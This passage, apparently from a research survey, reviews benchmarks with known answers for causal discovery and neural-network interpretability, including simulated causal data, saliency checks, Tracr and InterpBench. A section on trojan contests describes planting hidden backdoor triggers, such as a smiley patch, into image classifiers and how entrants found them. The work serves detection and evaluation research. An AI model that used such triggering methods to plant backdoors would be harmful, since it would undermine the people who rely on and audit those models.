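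Suppose X has variance 1, and Y = 2X + noise, where the noise also has variance 1. Doubling X multiplies its variance by four, so Y has variance 4 + 1 = 5. Somebody who knows only these two variances can correctly guess that X is the cause.

Nobody designed NOTEARS to make this guess, but it does so because it selects the network with the smallest total prediction error. With no arrow, the error is the sum of the two variances, 1 + 5 = 6. An arrow from X to Y leaves X's variance of 1 unexplained but reduces Y's to the noise variance of 1, for a total of 2. An arrow from Y to X leaves Y's variance of 5 and reduces X's to 0.2, for a total of 5.2. The true direction, X to Y, has a much lower error because explaining the variable that varies more reduces the total more.

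Many analysts routinely rescale both variables to variance 1. The total error is then 1.2 in either direction, so it no longer shows which arrow is true. A change of units can even reverse the result. If X is a length recorded in millimetres instead of centimetres, its variance becomes 100. The total error is then 101 for the true arrow and 25 for the false one, so the method wrongly selects the arrow from Y to X. Units don't affect what causes what, so a method whose answer depends on them can go badly wrong when nobody knows the right scale.

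To measure the clue, Reisach and colleagues calculated the share of causal paths along which variance rises from start to end, which they called *varsortability*. It is 1 if sorting the variables by variance puts every cause before its effects, and about 0.5 if variance carries no information about the order. In the common simulations it averaged above 0.94. Much of this comes from how researchers choose the strengths of the arrows. They typically draw the size evenly between 0.5 and 2 and the sign at random, so two thirds of the arrows have a strength above 1 in size and pass on more variance than they receive. In commonly used simulations with curved relationships, the average was still above 0.71.

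They then built a deliberately crude method for comparison, which sorts the variables from least to most variable and predicts each one from those before it, using a standard regression that drops weak predictors. This method matched NOTEARS and GOLEM on networks of up to 50 variables. After the variables were rescaled, it did no better than a random ordering, and NOTEARS also became far worse. One version of GOLEM, which allows each variable its own noise level, improved a little but still failed to find the true network. Older methods that test whether variables are statistically independent do not depend on scale in this way, so the usual benchmark had made them look worse relative to the newer methods than they were.

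Reisach and colleagues also examined a real dataset of proteins that carry signals inside cells. Its varsortability was 0.57, close to chance, and neither NOTEARS nor GOLEM consistently did better than the other.

Rescaling the data before the contest removes only the simplest clue. Adding a third variable to the example, Z = 2Y + noise of variance 1, shows why. Z has variance 4 × 5 + 1 = 21. The correlation is 0.89 between X and Y and 0.98 between Y and Z, and rescaling changes neither. The noise stays the same size at every step while the inherited signal grows, so each variable is more strongly correlated with its cause than the one before. Given a chain of variables, one can therefore guess that the causal direction is the one in which the correlations get stronger. Reisach and colleagues found that this rule does better than chance on rescaled data, and also on data from a more careful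 simulation that shrinks the arrows' strengths to keep the variances comparable. In 2023 Reisach and other co-authors described a more general clue. The share of a variable's variance that all the other variables together can predict also tends to rise along the causal order, and rescaling does not change it.

Similarly, in an earlier climate-themed causal discovery contest at a machine learning conference, plain regression on the raw data beat the specialised causal methods because the size of the regression coefficients revealed which links existed.

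The simulated answers were correct, and a method that scored well really had recovered the network. But the simulation made the network recoverable by a route that may not exist in other data. Reisach and colleagues recommend that everyone who simulates such data report its varsortability and include the sorting recipe among the methods compared. If a new method can't beat that recipe, its score is very little evidence of its merit.

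### Simulated treatment effects

The best-known benchmark for treatment effects began as a real trial. The Infant Health and Development Program (IHDP) offered childcare and home visits to randomly chosen families of premature babies with low birth weight. In 2011 the statistician Jennifer Hill removed the treated children whose mothers were not white, so that the treated and untreated groups would differ as they often do outside trials. This left 139 treated and 608 untreated children, with 25 facts about each. Hill then replaced the real outcomes with simulated ones, so the treatment's effect on every child was known.

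Curth and van der Schaar (2021), in *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*, examined the version that machine learning researchers adopted as their standard. ("CATE" is the average effect among people with given characteristics.) Write *s* for a weighted sum of a child's characteristics, with weights drawn at random for each simulation. Leaving out a fixed adjustment, the expected outcomes are

without treatment: e^*s*

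with treatment: *s* − ω,

where the constant ω makes the average effect on the treated children equal to 4. An exponential grows very fast. As *s* goes from 1 to 2 to 4, e^*s* goes from 2.7 to 7.4 to 54.6, so a few children can have far larger effects than the rest.

Papers had repeatedly reported that TARNet beats causal forest by a wide margin on this benchmark. Curth and van der Schaar wanted to know why, since the methods differ in two ways. TARNet is a neural network that predicts both outcomes for each child and subtracts one from the other. Causal forest combines many decision trees and estimates the effect directly.

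The equations favour TARNet on both counts. Estimating an effect directly helps when the effect is simpler than the outcomes, but here the effect is a straight line minus an exponential, which is no simpler than the outcomes. Both outcomes also depend on the same sum *s*, and TARNet's design lets it use what it learns about one outcome to predict the other. The forest averages over similar children, which puts it at a further disadvantage for the children with the largest *s*, because the curve is steepest there and there are few similar children.

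The scoring then enlarges the gap. Researchers average the errors over 100 simulations with different random weights. The spread of the true effects ranges from 0.04 to 51.51 across simulations, so a handful of simulations can decide the average. For example, a method with an error of 0.8 in 99 simulations and 50 in the last would average 1.29. A rival with errors of 1 and 20 would average 1.19 and rank higher, despite doing worse in 99 of the 100 simulations. Something like this happened to the forests, which did better than the neural networks in the simulations with small spreads.

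Finally, Curth and van der Schaar changed one equation by adding e^*s* to the treated outcome as well, so that the exponential cancels and the effect is *s* − ω, which is linear in *s*. Almost every conclusion reversed. Causal forest was now the best method throughout, direct estimation beat subtraction, and neural networks had no clear advantage over forests.

Neither set of equations is the right one. Hill wrote the original as one of several test cases for a study mainly about average effects, and did not mean it to imitate any real outcome. The altered version may be closer to medicine, where researchers often assume that many characteristics affect how a patient does but only a few affect how well the treatment works. A researcher choosing a method for a real trial would need to know which version is closer to their trial, and they can't learn that from a single ranking on IHDP.

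Researchers still use the benchmark despite the criticism. *Asymmetrical Latent Representation for Individual Treatment Effect Modeling* (2025) calls it the baseline dataset for the field, and confirms that scores depend strongly on the few hardest simulations and do not reflect a method's average behaviour. *B-SLIM* (November 2026) also uses it, and refers readers to Curth's criticism. Besides the usual error, it reports whether a method ranks the children correctly and whether its estimates have the right scale. These extra measures are an improvement, but they all depend on the same equations.

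### Answers from real interventions

By DREAM's fifth round, enough laboratory evidence had accumulated to score entries on real organisms. *Wisdom of crowds for robust gene network inference* (Marbach, Costello and colleagues, 2012) compared 35 methods on a simulated network and on the gene networks of *E. coli* and yeast. The answers for *E. coli* came from a database of experimentally confirmed regulatory links, and those for yeast came from evidence of which proteins attach to the DNA near which genes.

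A different method won on each network. The best overall entry used random forests, which combine many decision trees, and it beat several well-established tools, but it came first only on *E. coli*. Averaging all the teams' rankings was a safer choice, and the combined ranking came first on the simulated network, third on *E. coli* and sixth on yeast. Marbach and colleagues then tested 53 predicted links in *E. coli* that nobody had reported before, and laboratory evidence supported 23 of them. Few other shared tasks on causes have led directly to new findings about the world.

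Researchers still use the three networks, so they can check whether later methods that do well on the simulation also do well on the organisms. These AUROCs come from *Fast and accurate inference of gene regulatory networks*, except KBoost's, which come from *KBoost*, the paper that introduced the method. GENIE3 is the random-forest method that won DREAM5.

| Method | Simulated | *E. coli* | Yeast |
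|---|---|---|---|
| KBoost | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| PLSNET | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| ENNET | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| PORTIA | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| GENIE3 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| TIGRESS | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| ARACNe-AP | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

KBoost has the highest score on the simulated network and almost the lowest on *E. coli*. GENIE3 is fifth on the simulated network but ties for first on *E. coli*, where no newer method in the table scores higher. On yeast, every method scores close to chance. Errors in the yeast answers may partly explain this, because a protein can attach near a gene without regulating it. Even so, someone who chose a method by its simulated score would have done badly. ImageNet rankings, by contrast, held up on a very different set of pictures.

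DREAM8, a challenge on protein signalling in breast cancer cells, had no trusted map. Teams had to draw a causal network for each of 32 combinations of cell type and chemical stimulus. *Prophetic Granger Causality to infer gene regulatory networks* describes how the organisers gave them data from cells treated with several inhibitors, drugs that block particular proteins, but held back the data for one inhibitor. An arrow from one protein to another means that blocking the first should change the second, so the organisers could check the submitted networks' predictions against the hidden data. *DREAMTools*, a software package that reproduces DREAM's scoring, describes this as a test of causal validity for cases where no correct network is available.

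Scoring on hidden interventions avoids simulation, but it checks less than comparison with a known network would. Suppose blocking A changes both B and C. A might act on each separately, or it might act on B, which then acts on C. Both networks predict the result, so they get the same score. Comparing them with a known network would distinguish them, as would a second experiment that blocks B. Researchers who study neural networks can separate such cases more easily, because they can change any internal value exactly and rerun the same input repeatedly.

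Biologists can now run such experiments in bulk by switching off one gene at a time in large numbers of cells and measuring the activity of the other genes in each cell. *CausalBench* (2022) collects more than 400,000 measurements of cells with a gene switched off, and scores a proposed network partly by whether its arrows match strong effects in the data. Methods that used the interventions scored no better than methods that only looked for patterns in untouched cells, even though in theory they should have a large advantage. Methods from causality theory also did not beat methods without that basis, although results on synthetic data had suggested they would.

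A public contest on the same kind of data followed in 2023. *The CausalBench challenge* (Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders et al., 2023) reports that the winning entries clearly improved on the earlier methods. The first results were disappointing because methods tuned on simulations had made poor use of the interventions, not because the interventions were useless. Once people could see a score based on real cells, they found better ways to use them within one contest. This may be the most encouraging precedent in either field, although the score measures agreement with observed effects and not with a known network.

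Physical devices can supply both real data and a known answer. *The Causal Chambers* (Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann, 2024) describes two boxes, a small wind tunnel and a tunnel in which light passes through polarising filters. A computer sets the fans, lamps and filters and reads the sensors, so it can carry out thousands of interventions quickly and cheaply. The physics is well understood, and Gamella and colleagues checked their causal map of each box by experiment before offering it as the answer. The noise and the strength of the causal effects come from the devices rather than from a convenient formula, which removes the most obvious source of the clues that Reisach's group found. A method that recovers how the boxes work has therefore passed a fairer test than most simulations offer. But the boxes are simple, and people designed them so that their parts could be controlled separately,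 so the same method may still fail on a cell.

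## What happened when the task was to recover the inside of a system?

A correct map of causes can still leave out what a system computes. For example, someone could work out which parts of a calculator affect which others without discovering that it adds. Mechanistic interpretability aims to identify the computation, so its closest precedents are tests in which researchers tried to explain a system that somebody already understood. These systems were a computer chip, programs that generate pictures, and image classifiers in which researchers had planted a feature or a fault.

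### A microprocessor in place of a brain

Neuroscientists rarely know whether their methods give correct explanations, because nobody has a full account of a brain to compare them with. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore applied the standard methods to a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves data between small stores called registers or sends data to an arithmetic unit. The arithmetic unit contains adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

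An earlier project had photographed the chip through a microscope and built a simulation of its 3,510 transistors that was accurate enough to run the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording treated the games as three behaviours of an animal, and recorded or disabled transistors as a neuroscientist might do with neurons. Their data were complete and free of noise, which is better than anyone gets from a brain.

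| Analysis | What it returned | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their wiring | Several "types", such as those that store a value and those that invert a signal | The chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups do not show how it computes |
| Disabling one transistor at a time | Transistors that only one game needs | These transistors do simple jobs, such as addition, that are not specific to any game |
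| Comparing a transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A strong relation for a few transistors | Those transistors do not directly control brightness |
| Looking for transistors that switch together | Weak links between pairs but strong coordination overall, as in brains | The simple way in which the transistors interact |
| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products and reveal little about the flow of information |
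| Testing whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | Some real influences, such as that of the registers on the accumulator, which holds results | The accumulator's influence on the registers in Pitfall |
| Reducing all activity to six patterns | Patterns that match the chip's clock and its read-write signal | How the chip uses these signals to run a program |

Disabling transistors is the chip's version of ablation. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each of the three games. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. Another 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. When a transistor stops only Donkey Kong, the experiment shows that the game depends on it, but not what the transistor does. It might belong to an adder that the other games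 don't use while starting up, rather than have a function specific to Donkey Kong.

The last method in the table resembles a sparse autoencoder, though it used six learned components instead of thousands. Jonas and Kording chose six because that gave the most interpretable results, then compared the components with 25 known signals in the chip. One component closely followed the clock, and another followed the switch between reading and writing memory. Both are real variables in the chip, but knowing that a chip has a clock and uses memory explains little about how it runs a program.

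Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a chip differs greatly from a brain, but argue that many of the differences make the chip easier to study. It has one kind of transistor, no randomness and relatively few parts. They see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on brains.

*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, argues that engineers design computers in deliberately independent layers, so the people who design transistors don't need to know anything about games. A brain, however, develops gradually, and each change has to work with everything already there. Training changes a neural network gradually too. This gradual change may tie individual parts more closely to things in the outside world, which would explain why brains have cells that respond to a particular person and why researchers find so many interpretable parts in language models.

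This is plausible, and it makes a method's failure on the chip weaker evidence that the method will fail on a trained network. But finding many interpretable parts doesn't show that the interpretations are right. The chip also had parts that looked meaningful, and the natural interpretations of them were wrong.

Jonas and Kording thought they would have learned more if they had made the chip repeat a single operation, or had known to look for an adder. Researchers who study neural networks can do both, by choosing inputs that isolate one task and by using interchange interventions to test for a proposed algorithm.

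The study gave no numerical score, only a comparison with what engineers know, so nobody could use it to rank methods. Jonas and Kording hoped that neuroscientists would adopt processors as a test bed, but the study seems to have been influential mainly as a warning, which people still cite in arguments about interpretability.

### The factors behind a picture

Research on disentangled representations had automatic scores and many competing methods, which the chip study lacked. Suppose a program draws simple pictures from settings for shape, size and position. A method is given only the pictures and learns to summarise each one as a short list of numbers. The summary is *disentangled* if each number tracks one setting, so that changing the size, for example, changes only one number. Researchers know the settings behind every picture, so they can score the summary. The problem is much like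 finding a featurizer whose coordinates match a network's causal variables.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can solve this problem in general from the pictures alone. A simple case shows why. Imagine a program that places a dot by drawing two independent numbers from the same bell curve, *a* for how far right the dot goes and *b* for how far up. Another program draws the dot's position along the two diagonals instead:

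*u* = (*a* + *b*) / √2

*v* = (*a* − *b*) / √2

Both programs scatter dots in the same round cloud, and *u* and *v* are just as independent of each other as *a* and *b*, so nobody can tell from the dots alone which program drew them. But moving a dot to the right changes only *a* in the first program and both *u* and *v* in the second. A summary perfectly disentangled for the first program is therefore completely mixed up for the second.

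The theorem extends this to any two or more independent factors that vary continuously, even when the cloud isn't round. Infinitely many other sets of factors, in which every new factor depends on every old one, would produce the same pictures. A method can find the right set only if its designers build in an assumption that favours that set and is true of the data. Locatello and colleagues note that real data may have enough structure for this, so the theorem does not rule out success in practice. Sparse autoencoders, for example, assume that only a few features are active at once.

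Locatello and colleagues then tested six leading methods. Each method trains a network to compress a picture into ten numbers and rebuild the picture from them, and adds its own penalty to encourage disentanglement. The team trained every method with six penalty strengths on seven collections of pictures. They repeated each combination with 50 random seeds, which determine chance details of training such as the network's initial weights. This produced 12,600 networks.

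On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. A lucky run with a bad setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one, and no method was consistently best. Someone who trained each method a few times could easily have mistaken luck for an improvement. The study fixed the six penalty strengths in advance, so some methods might have done better with other values.

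This much luck would be tolerable if users could recognise the good runs. Someone who knows the true factors can do that, but the people who need such a method don't know them. Measures that don't require knowing the factors, such as how accurately a network rebuilds its pictures, did not reliably identify the good runs. Locatello and colleagues also tried picking the settings that scored best in one case and reusing them in another. With the same pictures and scoring rule but a new seed, the chosen settings did at least as well as a random choice 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% with different pictures, and to 54.9%, little better than chance, when the scoring rule was different too.

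It was also unclear whether a high disentanglement score was useful. Locatello and colleagues tested the expectation that disentangled summaries would help later systems learn from fewer examples. They compared accuracy after 100 examples with accuracy after 10,000 and found that higher scores did not reliably go with more efficient learning. They add that this might change with methods that achieve disentanglement more dependably.

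They recommended that researchers state their assumptions, show a practical benefit, and test on varied data. They also encouraged work that gives methods more information, such as video or groups of related pictures. Locatello's thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), lists later papers on correlated data, more realistic settings, separating a scene into objects, and learning causal variables. The benchmark did not produce a winning method for the original problem, but it helped persuade some leading researchers to work on a different and probably more useful one.

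### Features that the classifier must be using

A *feature attribution* method scores how much each part of an input mattered to a network's output. For a photograph, the result is usually a heat map called a saliency map. These maps are hard to check. If a map highlights the outline of a bird, the classifier may have relied on the outline, or the method may highlight outlines regardless of what the classifier uses.

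Julius Adebayo, Moritz Hardt and others tested for the second possibility in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing a classifier's learned weights with random ones. A random network has learned nothing about birds, so a map that explains the network should change a great deal. Plain gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel, passed the test, and so did a method called Grad-CAM. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes both as essentially edge detectors.

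The verdict may have been too general. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes a modified check that used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed it, which suggests that the result depends partly on the task. Either way, randomising the weights can show that a map has little to do with the network, but not which map would be correct.

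Researchers can know what an attribution map should highlight only if they control what the classifier uses. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted ten kinds of object into ten kinds of scene to make 100,000 pictures. They trained one classifier to name the object and another to name the scene. Removing the objects reduced the first classifier's accuracy to chance but didn't lower the second's, so a good method should give the object much more weight for the first classifier than for the second. Some methods were more likely than others to highlight features that mattered little to the classifier, but the ranking of the methods changed with the scoring rule.

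Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, placed every bird against the sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The classifier learned to go by the background. It predicted the animal paired with the background 97% of the time when the picture had no animal in it. The saliency maps highlighted the background, but they were much less useful for finding mislabelled training pictures, because a picture's map looked much the same with the wrong label as with the correct one. Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to judge whether various classifiers were ready for sale. The participants had the maps but relied mainly on the classifiers' predictions.

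Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found a flaw in the ground truth for the bird and dog pictures. A classifier trained on those pictures could also do well using only the animal, so a correct attribution map would not necessarily highlight only the background.

Their own design removes this ambiguity. They took photographs of two bird species and reassigned the labels at random with equal probability, so that the birds carried no information about the labels. Then they altered all the pictures with one label, but not the other, for example by adding a watermark. A classifier that gets more than 95% of new pictures right must be using the watermark or its absence. Nearly all the weight in the saliency map should therefore fall on the watermark's location.

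None of the five methods tested consistently achieved this. The best, SHAP, put an average of 69% of the weight in the right area when that area covered 40% of the picture. A map that spread its weight evenly would have scored 40%. The maps were also better at showing the presence of a watermark than its absence, so they could mislead people about why a classifier gave a negative answer.

Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on attention weights, which some researchers treat as showing which words a language network relied on. They labelled beer reviews positive or negative at random, then changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones, so the articles were the only clue to the label. The network classified more than 97% of the reviews correctly, yet the articles got just 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. Networks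 that first select a few words and then classify the review from those alone mostly selected the articles. But when the reviews also contained articles unrelated to the label, these networks sometimes selected those too.

In the largest comparison, *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier to associate small patches with wrong answers. They then ran 16 attribution methods on pictures containing the patches, along with a simple edge detector that does not use the classifier. Only occlusion, which covers part of a picture and measures how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. On average, five of the six methods that alter the input beat it, but only one of the ten that use gradients did. This modestly supports methods that intervene, such as ablation and activation patching.

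Some of the people who develop these methods have changed their practice. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends the randomisation test to networks that locate objects, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to its own new method. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) uses a planted background to help choose among methods. However, the standard software library that Casper and colleagues used in 2023 still included Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM.

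There is less evidence of change among people who only use the maps. Zhou and colleagues advise them to first train a classifier that has to use a known feature and check that their chosen method finds it. This check may not be enough, because explanation methods can often confirm a misleading signal that somebody already suspects but struggle to reveal an unexpected one, according to *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022).

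### Contests to find trojans

A *trojan* is a fault that somebody deliberately trains into a network, so that a trigger in the input causes a particular wrong output. It is a good test of whether a method can reveal the unexpected, because only the organisers know the trigger.

Casper and colleagues planted 12 trojans in an ImageNet classifier by altering or relabelling a small share of its training pictures. Four of the triggers were patches, such as a smiley emoji that made the classifier output "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. Four were visual styles, such as the texture of elephant skin applied to the whole picture. The other four were everyday objects that appeared naturally in photographs, such as a fork, which made the classifier output "cicada" only 30.8% of the time.

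They then tested nine methods that create or select images to show what pushes a classifier towards a given answer. For each method, 100 people looked at ten images per trojan and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. With the best method, they chose correctly 49% of the time, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing. No method worked on the style triggers. Images designed to excite neurons inside the network were less helpful than those designed to excite the output itself, which is discouraging for attempts to explain a network's behaviour one neuron at a time.

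The 49% became the score to beat in a public contest that ran from September 2023 to March 2024. The organisers' laboratory, MIT CSAIL, lists a $4,000 prize for the best new method on its page *Challenges and Prizes*. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes four entries, one of which set a new record. The winning team had modified a method from the original study. By then, at least one method had helped people find each of the patch and object triggers, but the style triggers were still too hard.

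The classifier also contained four secret trojans. Entrants knew the wrong answer each trojan caused, but not its trigger. Two of the five entries found all four triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), two found three, and the last found one.

These results are impressive, but both entries with a perfect score compared the classifier with one that had no trojans. One of them, TextCAVs, listed the concepts that affected the trojaned classifier much more than the clean one. Someone looking for unknown faults in an ordinary network usually has no faultless copy to compare it with. As with variance in simulated causal networks, the way the organisers made the problem left a clue that may not exist elsewhere. Trojans also tend to create unusually strong links between trigger and output, so Casper and colleagues warn that they may be much easier to find than ordinary faults.

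Few people have entered such contests. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* describes an earlier one, whose organisers hoped it would yield insights for interpretability. Its detection track attracted at most 18 teams, according to *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), compared with more than 5,000 for the Netflix Prize. In 2023 organisers instead asked entrants to repair trojaned classifiers, and in 2025 to identify triggers in forecasting networks. Changing the problem can let researchers explore more questions, but it gives them less chance to make the small, repeated improvements that helped speech recognition.

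### Rejecting bad methods and finding good ones

Known answers were most useful for rejecting methods. A simple experiment showed that some saliency maps barely depended on the network they were supposed to explain, and a large study showed that apparent progress in disentanglement was often luck. The tests also needed checking, as the faulty answer key for the birds and dogs shows, but researchers can find and correct such a fault without waiting for a better method.

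These benchmarks did much less to produce good methods, for different reasons in each field. Nobody could compete on the chip study because it had no score. Disentanglement had scores and competitors, but the pictures alone did not contain enough information to determine the answer. In feature attribution, research groups mostly built their own tests, so they had no shared record to beat. The trojan contest had a public record, and entrants beat it within six months.

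That contest is the most encouraging of the four precedents, but entrants only had to find which inputs trigger a wrong answer. They could win without knowing how the classifier recognises a fork or how it gets from the fork to the word "cicada". A contest about those steps needs a network whose steps are already known, such as a transformer with a built-in circuit.

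## How can a network be made to contain a known mechanism?

Researchers have two main ways to build a transformer with a known mechanism. They can write a program and calculate weights that carry it out, which makes the mechanism certain but produces weights that look nothing like those of an ordinary network. They can also train a network on a task while forcing its components to behave like the variables of a chosen algorithm. The resulting weights look much more ordinary, but researchers have to check that the network implements the algorithm.

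### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that translates a program into the weights of a transformer, rather than into instructions for a computer chip. The program has to be in RASP, a small language whose operations all correspond to something a transformer can do. Some operations change the value at each position independently, as a multilayer perceptron does. Others select positions and average the values there, roughly as an attention head does.

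One of the paper's examples calculates, at every position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. The program has three lines, shown here with their results for the input "x a c x".

| Line of code | Meaning | Result | Component |
|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x = (tokens == "x")` | Mark each x with a 1 and everything else with a 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | Multilayer perceptron |
| `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` | At each position, look at that position and all earlier ones | Position 1; 1–2; 1–3; 1–4 | Attention head (where it looks) |
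| `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` | Average the marks at those positions | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 | The same attention head (what it copies) |

Tracr first works out which operations depend on which. It then lists every value each variable can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and input length are limited. Next, it turns each operation into a component and arranges the components in layers so that each comes after those it depends on. Finally, it calculates the weights.

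The components pass information through the *residual stream*, a list of numbers at each token position that every layer can read and add to. Tracr reserves separate entries in this list for each variable. The network for counting x's has 14 entries per position, of which 12 hold the input, one holds `is_x` and one holds `frac_prevs`.

The perceptron works as a lookup table that writes a 1 in the `is_x` entry wherever the token is x. The attention head gives each position a score of 100 if it should be attended to and 0 otherwise. A transformer turns these scores into weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Since e^100 is enormous, the selected positions share nearly all the weight equally. At the third position of "x a c x", the first three tokens get a weight of 1/3 each and the fourth gets almost nothing. The head therefore writes (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3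 in the `frac_prevs` entry.

The compiled network also contains an attention layer before the perceptron and another perceptron at the end. Both are idle and exist only because attention and perceptron layers have to alternate, so a circuit discovery method that includes either one has made a mistake. The correct circuit runs from the input to the first perceptron, then to the second attention layer and the output. Another edge carries the positions directly from the input to the second attention layer.

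No other construction gives such a complete answer, because the makers know what every entry means and which components matter. But most of the weights are zero, and a method could succeed by reading the entries one at a time, which would fail on an ordinary network. RASP also leaves out much of what language models do. Its selections are all or nothing, whereas an attention head can give a position any share of its attention, and a RASP program returns a definite answer instead of a probability for each possible next token.

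Lindner and colleagues tried to make the networks more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer entries. They froze the compiled weights and trained only a matrix that translates between the full set of entries and the smaller one, penalizing any difference from the original network in the final output or in any layer's output. The network for counting x's still worked with 6 entries instead of 14. A network that sorts numbers also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but some of its layers no longer produced the same output as the compiled layers. The compiled network records where each number should go by putting a 1 in one of several entries, while the compressed network seems to record it as the size of a single entry. Even this restricted training changed the mechanism enough that the compiled program was no longer an exact answer key.

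They advise treating success on compiled networks as "a minimum bar" for an interpretability method, but add that a method might also fail there because it relies on something only real networks have. A failure should therefore be investigated, as it was when the respected gene-network algorithm did no better than chance on DREAM3's simulated cells.

### Training a network to follow an algorithm

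Interchange interventions normally test whether a trained network follows an algorithm. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) used them to train networks to follow one. The goal was to make networks generalise better by following a structure that people already understood, not to build benchmarks. Networks trained this way did generalise better on an image task and two language tasks.

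The researcher chooses an algorithm and assigns each of its variables to some part of the network. Training then repeats one step many times. It makes an interchange intervention on a variable and the part of the network assigned to it. If the algorithm and the network then give different outputs, it adjusts the weights to bring the network's output closer to the algorithm's. Write D for the penalty on a difference between two outputs, *b* for the base input and *s* for the second input. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is then

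L_interchange = the sum over pairs (*b*, *s*) of D(algorithm on *b* with the variable from *s*, network on *b* with the assigned part from *s*).

Geiger and colleagues show what this adds to ordinary training with a tiny network that should answer "true" only if both its inputs, *p* and *q*, are true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, it calculates two internal values,

*h*₁ = 0.45*p* + 0.05*q*

*h*₂ = 0.05*p* + 0.5*q*,

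and answers "true" if they add up to more than 1. The total is 1.05 when both inputs are true and at most 0.55 otherwise, so the network is always right.

The chosen algorithm stores *p* in one variable, matched to *h*₁, and *q* in another, matched to *h*₂. With (false, true) as the base input and (true, false) as the second input, an intervention replaces the base value of the *p* variable with its value from the second input. Both of the algorithm's variables are then true, so it outputs "true". The network has *h*₁ = 0.45 from the second input and *h*₂ = 0.5 from the base, which add up to 0.95, so it outputs "false". The network was right on ordinary inputs only because each internal value contained a little of the other input. The network and the algorithm gave the same output on 26 of the 32 possible interventions (81.25%). A single training update raised the weights 0.45 and 0.5 by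 about 0.05 each and lowered the threshold to about 0.95, after which the outputs matched on all 32.

Geiger and colleagues prove that if the loss reaches zero over every pair of inputs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Most tasks have far too many pairs to try, so researchers train and test on a sample.

### Keeping other components out of the circuit

This guarantee covers only the parts of the network that the researcher has assigned to a variable, because training never intervenes on the rest. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a network that should calculate 3*x* + 2 using only one of its three nodes. Suppose this node does output 3*x* + 2, but the other two output *x* and −*x*, and the network adds all three. The answers are correct because the extra terms cancel. Swapping the assigned node's output also gives the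 right result, so the interchange loss is zero.

But the other two nodes still affect the output. If the base input is 1 and the second input is 4, the correct output is 5. Swapping only the node that outputs *x* changes its contribution from 1 to 4, so the network outputs 8. A circuit discovery method that reported this node would describe the network correctly but be marked wrong under the answer key.

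Gupta and colleagues therefore added another loss. In *strict* interchange intervention training, the researcher also swaps nodes that have no role in the algorithm, and penalises any change in the answer:

L_strict = the sum over pairs (*b*, *s*) of D(correct answer for *b*, network on *b* with an unassigned node from *s*).

An ordinary loss keeps the network accurate when nobody is interfering with it:

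L_behaviour = the sum over inputs *b* of D(correct answer for *b*, network on *b*).

Training reduces all three losses, weighted as the researcher chooses. In the 3*x* + 2 example, the strict loss would push both spare nodes towards a constant output. A constant is harmless here because swapping it changes nothing, but the spare nodes can still add something to the output.

Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, noticed another possible loophole. Gupta and colleagues had swapped only one unassigned node at a time. Two unassigned attention heads could both repeat the work of the head in the circuit, and a later perceptron could compare the heads and ignore whichever one had been swapped. No single swap would then change the answer, even though the unassigned heads were helping to compute it. Anders and Garriga-Alonso instead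 include each unassigned node in the swap with a probability of 50%, so two unassigned heads are swapped together a quarter of the time. Swapping all the unassigned nodes every time would miss the nodes that output *x* and −*x*, because their outputs still cancel when both come from the same second input.

They speculated that networks learn such backups but did not demonstrate it. Gupta and colleagues used the random subsets for the 69 networks they added later, but they compared methods on 16 networks made with the earlier procedure.

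### The networks in InterpBench

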